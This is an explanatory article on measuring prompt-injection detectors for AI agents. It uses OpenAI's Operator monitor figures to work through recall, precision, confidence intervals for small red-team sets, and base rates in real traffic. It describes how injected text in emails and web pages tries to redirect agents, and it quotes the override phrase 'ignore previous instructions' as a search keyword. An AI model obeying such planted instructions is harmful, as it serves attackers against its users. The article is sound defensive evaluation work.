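# Evaluating prompt-injection detectors on small red-team sets: recall, precision and what sample size can show

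## What a detector does and how its score is produced

A prompt-injection detector is a program that screens what an AI agent reads and flags content meant to take over the agent. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as browsing the web, sending email or calling other software tools. Companies that build agents often test their detectors on a red-team set, a collection of attacks that hired testers or purpose-built programs produced to break the system, and then publish one or two percentages. Many of these sets hold only a few dozen or a few hundred attacks, so it matters a good deal how the percentages are calculated.

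### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads and intended to make the model follow someone other than its user. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for the browsing agent Operator, gives a harmless example. Operator looked at screenshots of a web browser and clicked and typed much as a person would. In the example, a user asks it to check a Gmail inbox, where one email has a subject line addressed to Operator with an instruction to take a survey. Operator reports the email, attributes the survey request to the user, who never mentioned a survey, and asks whether to go ahead.

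This kind of injection is called "indirect" because it reaches the model through a web page, an email or tool output. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model.

An agent can treat text in an email as a trusted instruction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace this weakness to the loop in which agents run. The model receives instructions from the developer and the user and chooses a tool call. The tool runs, and its output joins those instructions in the context, the text from which the model chooses its next step. Markers in the context separate trusted instructions from untrusted tool output, but the model processes all of it as one sequence and nothing enforces the separation.

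### Where the detector sits and what it returns

Most detectors sit between the tools and the agent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a detector that reads each tool output before the agent does. If it flags one, the system either drops that output or stops the task and asks a person. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters the context of its Claude models and changes how Claude behaves when it detects an attack. Operator's detector, which OpenAI calls a monitor, supervised the agent while it worked and paused it when the screen seemed to contain an injection. The user then chose whether to resume, so a flag did not by itself end an attack.

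A detector typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and whoever deploys it sets a threshold above which it flags the item. In a typical set-up, the experiments in *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents robust to injection, run Meta's 86-million-parameter classifier Prompt Guard 2 on every new tool response, with a threshold of 0.5. (The score in that set-up measures safety, so the detector flags responses that score below 0.5 instead of above it.) A short notice then replaces the entire flagged response, including any useful material in it. Such coarse treatment is common. Of 41 papers on defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only six describe defences that work on pieces smaller than a whole message or block of data.

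Small classifiers can read only a limited amount of text at once. For the ones Liu tested, the limits range from 512 to 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words). For Prompt Guard, Liu split long inputs into segments and kept the highest score. For most of the others, Liu followed the usual practice of cutting the text off at the limit, so an injection after that point was not scored.

A detector can give harmless text a high score. In a simulated banking task with no attacker, a tool returned a message confirming that it had updated the user's password. PIGuard, another small classifier, gave that message the maximum score of 1.00. A deployment that drops flagged outputs would have failed the task.

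Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, sometimes sharply. Liu ran PIGuard on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged roughly three quarters of the outputs that contained an attack and a fifth of those that did not. Liu then adjusted the threshold until the detector flagged only 1% of the harmless outputs. On the same data, the detector then caught only 2.1% of the attacks. A detection rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

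Detectors also differ in the information they use. A small classifier such as Prompt Guard 2 is trained on labelled examples and scores the text alone, which is fast and takes little compute. A prompted language model can also take the user's request into account. Liu gave a general-purpose model the request and one tool output, asked whether the output contained an attempt to get the assistant to do something the user had not asked for, and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score. This requires a full run of a much larger model for every tool output. A monitor of the agent's actions compares the tool call the agent is about to make with the user's task. It does not need to recognise the malicious text, but the agent has already read that text by the time the monitor intervenes.

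### Four counts and the rates they give

To measure any of these detectors, testers assemble a set of items labelled in advance as attacks or harmless. An item may be a screen, a document or a tool output, depending on what the detector reads. The testers run the detector at a fixed threshold and count four outcomes: attacks caught, attacks missed, harmless items flagged and harmless items passed.

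The last column of the table uses an invented test with 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless items. The detector flags 90 of the attacks and 30 of the harmless items. It blocks everything it flags, and the agent follows the instructions in four of the ten attacks that get through.

| Measure | Calculation | Invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + attacks missed) | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
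| Precision | attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + harmless items flagged) | 90 ÷ 120 = 75% |
| False-positive rate | harmless items flagged ÷ (harmless items flagged + harmless items passed) | 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3% |
| Attack success rate | attacks that the agent obeyed ÷ (attacks caught + attacks missed) | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, depends only on the attacks in the test. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 10%. The false-positive rate depends only on the harmless items. Precision depends on both groups, so it changes with the base rate, which is the share of screened items that are attacks. Testers choose the base rate when they build a test set, but in real use it depends on how often attacks occur.

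The attack success rate cannbe calculated from the four counts alone, because it depends on what the agent did. Testers have to run the agent on each attack and check whether it did what the attacker wanted. Some attacks fail even with no detector running, because the model does not follow the injected instructions. Attacks that succeed without a detector are called working attacks, and they are the only ones a detector can prevent from succeeding. A detector can therefore score well by catching attacks that would have failed anyway, and it can miss an attack without any harm to the user.

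The result also depends on which defences are switched on. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an automated attacker that tries and combines known techniques. It found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on its own, and 1.4% succeeded when the company's improved safeguards were added. A rate measured with every defence running is an end-to-end attack success rate, which comes closest to what a user cares about.

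### What OpenAI published about Operator

OpenAI tested Operator's monitor on 77 prompt-injection attempts from its red-teaming sessions and reported 99% recall and 90% precision. The monitor missed one attempt, which OpenAI described as borderline and said did not work on Operator. The company had tuned the monitor for high recall, which normally means more false alarms. Separately, the monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 benign screens from Operator's normal operation.

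Most of the four counts can be worked out from these numbers. One miss in 77 leaves 76 attacks caught, or 98.7%, which rounds to the published 99%. The 46 flagged screens give a false-positive rate of 0.34%, about one screen in 300. With 76 attacks caught, a precision of 90% implies about eight false alarms. Counting the 46 flagged screens as the false alarms would instead give a precision of 76 out of 122, or 62%, so the 90% figure was presumably calculated on some other group of harmless items. OpenAI did not publish the size of that group or describe what was in it.

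OpenAI also reported that, after testers made new discoveries during one red-teaming session, it raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. This is good evidence that the developers could respond quickly to attacks they knew about. It also shows that recall was 79% after those discoveries, before the update. OpenAI did not specify which attacks the two percentages cover, or whether it scored the update on the same attacks that prompted it.

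OpenAI first had staff from its safety, security and product teams probe a version of the model with no safeguards. It then added a first round of protections and opened Operator to outside testers, who lived in twenty countries and between them spoke two dozen languages. Because Operator had access to the live internet, OpenAI advised these testers to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, and in some cases they built mock websites, databases and emails to show that an attack was possible. OpenAI acknowledged that the findings might therefore not capture the worst real-world risks. It did not report how many people wrote the 77 attempts, or how many of the attempts were variations on one idea.

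A second set of tests measured the model rather than the monitor. OpenAI compiled 31 automatically checkable injection scenarios to which some older version of the model had been susceptible. Susceptibility was 62% with no mitigations, 47% with only written instructions to the model, and 23% for the final model. OpenAI cautioned that not every scenario was an actual concern. Its staff reviewed the examples by hand and found only one that still truly worried them. The monitor caught that one, and so didawatch mode, a separate safeguard that pauses Operator on sensitive sites, such as email, whenever the user stops paying attention.

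The results on the 31 scenarios come closer to an attack success rate than anything in the monitor's results. But OpenAI picked these scenarios because earlier versions had failed on them, so the 62% does not estimate how often injections work in general. Seven scenarios out of 31 make 23%, but no whole number out of 31 gives 62% or 47%. Averaging over repeated runs could produce those figures, though OpenAI offered no explanation.

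These figures date from January 2025, and Operator no longer exists as a separate product. A later note on OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025), says the company folded Operator into ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. The figures don't show how well OpenAI's current detectors perform, but they are a useful example because they include counts, which later disclosures have tended to omit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) mentions "multiple automated monitors and filters" against injections but gives no recall or precision for them, and its injection scores cover only the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often attacks succeed. On 1,810 curated attacks, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, against 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's prompt-injection section gives no recall or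 precision for a detector.

The 99% recall in the Operator figures comes from 77 attempts with one miss, and another 77 attempts of the same kind might have given a different result. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

The figures also depend on which attacks and which harmless items they cover. OpenAI tested the monitor on a fixed set of attempts from its own sessions, whereas an adaptive attacker revises an attack in response to the defence. The harmless screens came from Operator's normal use before its public release, and the mix may have changed once customers began using it.

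Operator ignored the one attempt that the monitor missed, but OpenAI did not report how many of the other 76 would have worked without the monitor. It is therefore unclear from the monitor's score how vulnerable the agent itself is.

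## How precisely a small set measures recall

OpenAI tested Operator's monitor on 77 attacks, and it caught 76. Readers usually want to know what share it would catch of all the attacks the same red-teamers might have written. Any estimate of that share from 77 attacks is rough, and the better methods give a range from about 93% to almost 100%.

### The binomial model

The standard calculation assumes that the detector catches each attack with the same probability r, which is its true recall, and that the outcome for one attack has no bearing on the outcome for another. The number of attacks caught out of n then follows the binomial distribution. The probability of catching exactly k of them is

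P(k caught) = C(n, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attacks out of n.

This formula gives the chance that a weaker detector would do as well as Operator's monitor did. A detector with a true recall of 97% has about a 32% chance of missing at most one of 77 attacks, so a published score of 99% would not be surprising for such a detector. The chance falls to about 10% at a true recall of 95% and to 2.5% at 93%.

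We can assume every attack has the same chance of detection, even though some are harder to spot than others, as long as the attacks are drawn independently. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. If we treat attacks the same way, each has the same chance of detection before it is drawn, equal to the average over that population.

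Rerunning the test on the same attacks is of limited use. A small classifier with a fixed threshold gives the same answer each time, so the uncertainty comes entirely from which attacks are in the set. A prompted language model can vary from run to run, and averaging several runs reduces that variation but not the uncertainty from the choice of attacks.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Red-teamers who find a trick that works tend to write several versions of it, and a detector that catches one version will probably catch the others. These related attacks, which a later section examines, usually make the true uncertainty larger than the intervals below show.

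### Four intervals for 76 out of 77

The simplest interval, often named after the statistician Abraham Wald, relies on the central limit theorem. According to this theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard error measures how much the observed recall would typically vary between repeated tests. Writing p for the observed recall, the interval is

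p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 76 out of 77, p is 0.987 and the standard error is 0.0129, so the interval runs from 96.2% to 101.2%. The upper end is impossible because recall can't exceed 100%. The lower end is too high because the formula calculates the standard error as if the true recall were 98.7%, and the standard error shrinks towards zero as recall approaches 100%. A detector with a true recall of 93% would produce much more variable scores.

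The Wilson interval corrects this by calculating the standard error afresh for each candidate value of the true recall. It keeps every value r for which the observed recall lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r) ÷ n). Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z standing for 1.96, gives

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

This interval is centred on the recall calculated after adding roughly two caught attacks and two missed ones to the data. For Operator, the centre is 96.4% and the interval runs from 93.0% to 99.8%.

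The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly, without a normal approximation, and for this reason statisticians call it exact. Its lower end is the recall at which a result of 76 or more caught would have a probability of only 2.5%:

r^77 + 77 × r^76 × (1 − r) = 0.025

Solving this numerically gives a lower end of 93.0%. The upper end is the recall at which a result of 76 or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. Only a perfect score of 77 falls outside that range, so the equation is 1 − r^77 = 0.025, which gives 99.97%.

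A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the true recall before the test. A uniform prior treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 76 catches and one miss, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + 76 and 1 + 1. Its middle 95% runs from 93.1% to 99.7%.

| Method | 95% interval for 76 out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation (Wald) | 96.2% to 101.2% |
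| Wilson | 93.0% to 99.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 93.0% to 99.97% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 93.1% to 99.7% |

The last three methods use different reasoning, but their lower limits for recall agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point. At that limit, the monitor would miss 7% of attacks, or about one in 14. The observed miss rate was 1.3%, or one in 77. OpenAI's data are therefore compatible with a true miss rate more than five times the observed one, and also with a rate of one in 3,000, which corresponds to the upper limit of the exact interval for recall.

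The first three methods give confidence intervals, which show what values of the true recall are compatible with the data but not how probable those values are. The Bayesian method does give probabilities, provided one accepts the prior. With the uniform prior, there is about a 9% probability that the monitor's true recall is below 95%, and about an 82% probability that it is below 99%. The second probability is high because one miss in 77 is a recall of 98.7%, which rounds to 99% but is slightly below it, and because the prior allows for many values well below that.

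The result also depends heavily on a single item. If OpenAI had decided that the borderline attempt the monitor missed was not an attack, the monitor would have caught 76 out of 76, and the lower end of the exact interval would have risen from 93.0% to 95.3%.

### When a detector misses nothing

The normal approximation fails most visibly when a detector catches every attack. Observed recall is then 100%, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, whether the set contains three attacks or three thousand. Medical researchers have long faced the same problem with treatments that have caused no serious harm so far, and *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the commonly used approximate methods cannot handle such cases.

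The binomial model gives a simple answer. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n attacks is (1 − m)^n. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 77 attacks without a miss, m is 3.8%. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives a quick estimate. When m is small, the logarithm of 1 − m is close to −m, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, so m is roughly 3 ÷ n. This is the "rule of three". Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons who reported operations with no deaths to apply the rule, and stated it for samples larger than 30. At n = 30 the rule gives 10% and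 the exact formula 9.5%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example from the 1983 paper. An established contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. The lack of reactions is weak evidence that the new agent is safer, because a group of 167 patients given the old agent would also have none about 78% of the time. A new detector with no misses on a small set may likewise be no better than the detector it replaces.

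Bayesian methods also give a bound here, but the choice of prior matters more than usual. A uniform prior gives a bound of about 3 ÷ (n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. Winkler and colleagues showed that other priors also meant to express ignorance can give much lower bounds. For a detector that catches 77 out of 77, the uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 3.8% on the miss rate. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on values near 0% and 100%, gives about 2.5%.

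Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use a prior based on what they know. In the contrast-agent example, a prior centred on the old agent's risk lowers the upper bound from 1.8% to 0.11%. Such a prior is reasonable when the new drug resembles the old one, but harder to defend for a detector. Past performance may be a poor guide to how well a detector catches attacks designed to evade it, and a company that assumes high recall in its prior raises its own estimate. An advantage of the uniform prior is that a company cannot adjust it to make its product look better.

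They also warn against using a worst-case bound in a further calculation. The newborn daughter of one of the three was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Their best estimate of that rate, which drew on medical advice, gave her a 5.3% chance, so the supposedly cautious figure had made the disorder look less likely. Similarly, the 3.8% bound for a detector with 77 catches out of 77 shows how high the miss rate might be, but it is not a forecast. With the uniform prior, the expected miss rate is 1.3%.

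### How the interval changes with the size of the test

The table gives exact two-sided 95% intervals for recall in tests of five sizes. They allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the lower end for a perfect score is 0.025^(1/n), slightly below the rule-of-three value.

| Attacks tested | No misses | One miss | Five misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 88.4% to 100% | 82.8% to 99.9% | 65.3% to 94.4% |
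| 77 | 95.3% to 100% | 93.0% to 99.97% | 85.5% to 97.9% |
| 150 | 97.6% to 100% | 96.3% to 99.98% | 92.4% to 98.9% |
| 300 | 98.8% to 100% | 98.2% to 99.99% | 96.2% to 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% to 100% | 99.4% to 99.997% | 98.8% to 99.8% |

No result on 77 attacks could have established a recall of 99%. Even with a perfect score, the lower end of the confidence interval would have been 95.3%. With a perfect score on 300 attacks, it would have been 98.8%, still below 99%.

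A handful of outcomes can also shift the interval noticeably when the set is small. Going from no misses to one lowers the bottom of the interval by almost six percentage points with 30 attacks, compared with 0.2 points with 1,000.

Two tests with nearly the same observed recall can provide different amounts of evidence. One miss in 77 is a recall of 98.7%, and five misses in 300 is 98.3%. The lower end of the interval is 93.0% for the smaller test and 96.2% for the larger one. A reader who sees only the two recall percentages would probably prefer the detector with the smaller test, although these results don't show that it is better.

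### Whether the normal approximation is good enough

The normal approximation is still the most common way to put error bars on test results for AI models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred cases. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem.) They tested the approximation on simulated results, where the true success rate is known. They drew 100 true rates uniformly from between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases). For each of these 80,000 simulated tests, they calculated intervals by several methods. They then measured each method's coverage, which is the proportion of its intervals that contained the true rate.

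A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, a rate called its coverage. With 100 cases, the normal approximation reached only 92.5% coverage, and it did worse on smaller sets. The bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and bases the interval on the spread of their averages, also fell short. Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 such samples each time, so the shortfall did not come from drawing too few. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% coverage at all four set sizes. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary, so their coverage was above 95%.

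The bootstrap works poorly on Operator's result because it can only reuse the 77 outcomes that OpenAI observed, and only one of these is a miss. About 37% of the new samples would leave that miss out and show a recall of 100%. The resulting interval runs from 96.1% to 100%, which is almost as optimistic as the normal approximation. If the monitor had missed nothing, every new sample would have shown 100% recall, and the interval would again have had zero width.

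Bowyer and colleagues call a drop in coverage from 95% to 92.5% "fairly catastrophic". That 92.5% is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, and the normal approximation performs much worse near the top of that range, where a good detector's recall lies. A detector with a true recall of 98.7% will get a perfect score on about 37% of 77-attack tests, and each time the normal approximation will give 100% with no margin of error. Its supposed 95% intervals therefore contain the true recall only about 63% of the time.

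The Wilson interval can also have low coverage when true recall is near 100%. If a detector's true recall is 99.8%, a 77-attack test will produce at least one miss about 14% of the time. A single miss gives a Wilson interval that ends at 99.77%, just below the true value, so coverage is about 86%. The interval then slightly understates recall, which is the safer error for a security product. The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95% under the binomial model, so it is the better choice when a company wants to claim a very high recall, even though it is somewhat wider.

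Miller argues for the simpler method, which relies on the central limit theorem, and regards the bootstrap as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. The theorem applies to any test with many questions and scores of finite variance, whether the scores are pass/fail or fractional. The same framework extends to groups of related questions and to comparisons between two models. Readers can also calculate the interval from the published score and its standard error.

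These advantages are real, and Bowyer and colleagues do not dispute them for large tests. They accept that the normal approximation is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold, and they chose their title to avoid implying a fixed number of cases at which it becomes reliable. They object that it is hard to tell in advance whether a test is large enough, while the alternatives are just as easy to calculate and perform no worse on large sets. They also found that, on small sets, the intervals from the extensions to related questions and model comparisons contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level. Miller suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions, and at that size the two sides disagree little.

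For recall, the number of misses is a better guide to whether the normal approximation is reliable than the number of attacks. Miller's illustration includes an invented score of 83.6% on a coding test with 164 problems, or about 27 failures. The normal approximation works well there, even with fewer than 200 cases. It gives an interval of 77.9% to 89.3%, close to the Wilson interval of 77.2% to 88.5%. But with one miss in 1,000 attacks, the normal approximation gives 99.7% to 100.1%, while the exact interval starts at 99.4%, which allows for a miss rate nearly twice as high. In any test with 14 or more attacks, one, two or three misses push the upper end of the normal interval above 100%, and strong detectors often miss that few.

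Some reports combine recall and precision into an F-score. The most common version, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, and in terms of the four counts it equals

2 × attacks caught ÷ (2 × attacks caught + harmless items flagged + attacks missed)

F1 is not a simple average over test items, so the normal formula for a proportion does not apply. Analysts can adapt the formula with the delta method, a further approximation, but Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation instead. It adds one to each of the four counts and uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The analyst draws a few thousand sets of proportions from this distribution, calculates F1 for each, and reports the range of the middle 95% of F1 values. In their simulations, these intervals had close to the intended coverage, while bootstrap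 intervals again had too little.

For Operator, 76 attacks caught, one missed and the roughly eight false alarms implied by its precision give an F1 of 0.94. The Bayesian interval runs from about 0.89 to 0.97. (The number of harmless items passed does not affect F1.)

### Recall within categories

Developers often want to know which kinds of attack a detector misses, so recall broken down by category is more useful to them than a single total. The estimate for each category is less certain, though, because it uses only part of the data. For a given recall, the width of a confidence interval is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ √n, so dividing a set into four equal categories about doubles the width for each.

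*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of injection detectors for web agents, reports recall separately for several kinds of attack. For a recall of 61% on its 84 malicious comments and posts, it gives a 95% interval of 50% to 71%. PromptArmor, a detector that asks a general-purpose language model to look for injected instructions, caught 17 of the benchmark's 31 malicious emails and messages, or 55%. The 95% Wilson interval for that recall is 38% to 71%, so the detector might catch well over half of such messages or not much more than a third.

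The uncertainty also applies to detectors that catch nothing. Three of the detectors that Liu and colleagues tested caught none of the 31 emails and messages. The rule of three applies to zero catches as well as zero misses. A detector with a true recall of 9% would have about a 5% chance of catching none of the 31.

OpenAI didn't break down its 77 attempts by type. If they had fallen into seven equal categories of 11, recall would have been 100% in six of them, each with an exact interval from 72% to 100%. In the category with the miss, recall would have been 91%, with an interval from 59% to 99.8%. These intervals overlap widely, so the breakdown would have given no good reason to think the monitor was weaker there.

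Reporting recall for many categories also makes misleading results more likely. Each 95% interval has up to a 5% chance of excluding the true recall, so with eight independent categories, the chance that at least one interval does so can reach 34%. The category with the lowest measured recall will often have scored low by chance, and its recall will tend to rise on a fresh set of attacks even if the detector hasn't changed.

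Pooling the categories narrows the interval, but the pooled recall describes only that mix of attacks. Bowyer and colleagues point out that cases from different subtasks do not come from the same distribution, so a large total set does not justify a narrow interval for any one subtask. A detector that catches nearly all malicious pop-ups but few malicious emails can have a high pooled recall simply because the testers collected more pop-ups.

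## Precision, false alarms and the share of attacks in real traffic

When Operator's monitor pauses a task, the user has to judge whether the screen contains an attack. The 90% precision OpenAI reported applies only to the mix of attacks and harmless items in its test. On traffic with one attack in 10,000 screens, the same monitor would have a precision of about 3%, because harmless screens would set off nearly all the alarms.

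### From three rates to precision

Suppose a detector screens N items and a share b of them are attacks, so b is the base rate. With a recall of r, the detector flags N × b × r attacks. With a false-positive rate of f, it also flags N × (1 − b) × f harmless items. Precision is the number of attacks flagged divided by the number of all items flagged, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

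The same relationship is easier to read as a ratio of real alarms to false ones:

real alarms per false alarm = (r ÷ f) × (b ÷ (1 − b))

The detector and its threshold determine r ÷ f, the recall divided by the false-alarm rate. The traffic determines b ÷ (1 − b), the ratio of attacks to benign screens. Operator's monitor caught 76 of 77 attacks and flagged 46 of 13,704 benign screens, so r ÷ f is about 294. If attacks and benign screens were equally common, the monitor would raise about 294 real alarms for each false one. If one screen in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 0.29 real alarms for each false one.

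The table applies the formula to several mixes. Only the underlying counts come from OpenAI. The figures are calculated from those counts, assuming that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same as attacks become rarer.

| Share of screens that are attacks | Precision | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.7% | 0.003 |
| 1 in 100 | 75% | 0.3 |
| 1 in 179 (the 77 attacks pooled with the 13,704 benign screens) | 62% | 0.6 |
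| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 34 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 340 |

The published 90% falls between the first and second rows. It implies roughly eight false alarms, which could have come from test sets of very different sizes. If the set held 77 harmless items, eight false alarms would mean a false-positive rate of 10%. If the monitor flagged harmless items at the 0.34% rate of normal operation, the set would need about 2,400 of them to produce eight false alarms. The 90% figure is compatible with either, so it gives little idea of how often the monitor interrupts ordinary work.

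Recall has little effect on precision when attacks are rare. At one attack in 1,000 screens, perfect recall would leave precision at 23%. Lowering recall to 79%, its value before OpenAI's one-day update, would reduce precision to 19%. Keeping perfect recall and halving the false-positive rate would raise precision to 37%. To show that its alarms are trustworthy, a company therefore has to test on many harmless items, however many attacks its red-teamers have written.

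### The same problem in intrusion detection

Security researchers knew of this difficulty long before prompt injection. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the formula to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is forgetting how rare a condition is when interpreting a positive test. The paper introduces it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

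Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If ten records count as one event, the network produces 100,000 events a day. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, a detector that catches every intrusion raises about one false alarm a day, and 66% of its alarms are real. With a rate of one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and precision falls to 2%. At the lower false-positive rate, reducing recall from 100% to 70% lowers precision only to 58%.

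Axelsson concluded from this that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. Several detectors with published results had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for the imagined network. Axelsson also recommended comparing false alarms with the expected number of intrusions rather than the number of harmless events. Operator's false-positive rate of 0.34% amounts to 34 false alarms for each attack caught if one screen in 10,000 contains an attack.

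The imagined network had a single security officer, who received every alarm and probably had other duties. No one had studied how such officers respond to false alarms, so Axelsson relied on research into people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Operator's false alarms, in contrast, were spread over all its users, so each saw only a few.

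### How common injections are

A detector's precision in use depends on the share of attacks in its traffic, a base rate that companies rarely publish. The best public evidence comes from the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They reviewed the matches by hand, grouping similar ones, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. At this base rate, Operator's monitor would raise roughly 420 false alarms for each attack it caught.

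The keyword search itself is an example of low precision. Of the 20,350 pages it matched, more than half (10,674) contained no real injection. That is about one false match per 112,000 pages, a false-positive rate hundreds of times lower than that of Operator's monitor. Most matches were still wrong because real injections were about as rare as false matches.

Google had the same problem when it scanned a web archive of two to three billion pages a month. Most of the text that matched known injection patterns was harmless, and much of it came from research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google therefore had its Gemini model judge the intent of the matching text, and had people check the results.

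A crawl of the web is only a rough guide to what an agent reads. The keyword search missed injections with unusual wording, so the true share of pages is higher than one in 124,000. But the confirmed pages came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts, and most agents would never visit them. The base rate also depends on how the detector reads a page. Across their full collection, which included two other sources, Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of injections in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. These injections would reach a detector that reads the page's code, but not one that uses screenshots, as Operator's did.

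Attackers can also change the base rate. Anyone can email a person whose agent reads the inbox, so a targeted user may face far more attacks than the web average. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. If one in 10,000 screens contained an attack at the start, an increase of that size would raise the same monitor's precision from 2.9% to 3.7%.

A company can't easily work out the base rate by counting flags. With no attacks, Operator's monitor would flag 0.336% of screens, and with one attack in 10,000 it would flag 0.346%. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the false-positive rate, so someone has to check a sample of the flagged screens for attacks.

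### How precisely a test can measure false alarms

For 46 flags in 13,704 benign screens, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is about 0.25% to 0.45%. That interval is 0.2 percentage points wide, compared with almost seven for the monitor's recall, mainly because OpenAI had 178 times as many benign screens as attacks. Benign screens are easier to collect because every ordinary session produces more of them, while each new attack takes a red-teamer's time.

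The relative width of an interval depends on the number of errors as well as the number of items. With 46 false alarms, the upper end of the interval for the false-positive rate is less than twice the lower end. With a single miss, the interval for the miss rate runs from 0.03% to 7%, a factor of about 200. If one screen in 1,000 contains an attack, the uncertainty in the false-positive rate puts precision between 18% and 28%. Uncertainty about recall affects precision less. A recall of 93%, the bottom of its interval, would give a precision of 22%.

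Tests with few harmless items are much less informative. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) tested detectors for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to a language model. Language models wrote and labelled the test records, of which 311 were malicious, 342 safe and six borderline. Rai's own detector, which reads the question together with the fetched text, caught 99.4% of the malicious records and flagged 2.6% of the safe ones, with an interval of 1.4% to 4.9% for the false-positive rate.

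Nearly half of these records were attacks, so precision within the test was about 97%. If only one document in 1,000 were an attack, precision would be about 4%, with a range of 2% to 7% based on the interval for the false-positive rate.

Rai also ran Prompt-Guard-86M, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, on the fetched text alone. It caught 90.0% of the malicious records but also flagged 69.0% of the safe ones. Flagging 69% of records at random would catch about 69% of the attacks. Another public classifier, from the company ProtectAI, had almost the same recall, 88.8%, but flagged only 7.0% of the safe records. The Meta model would still rank slightly higher in a table that listed only recall.

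Precision within the test does not show the problem well either, since Prompt-Guard-86M reaches about 54% because the test contains so many attacks. At one attack in 1,000 documents, its precision would be 0.13%, so a flagged document would be barely more likely to contain an attack than one picked at random. Rai attributes the false alarms to ordinary instructional text, such as software documentation. Without the user's question, the model could not distinguish such instructions from injected ones.

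### False alarms per task

Users experience false alarms over a whole task, which may involve dozens of screens. If a task has k screens and each has the same independent chance f of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

OpenAI did not report how many screens a typical Operator task involved. At the monitor's false-positive rate of 0.34%, a 50-screen task would have a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. The interval for that rate gives a range of 12% to 20%.

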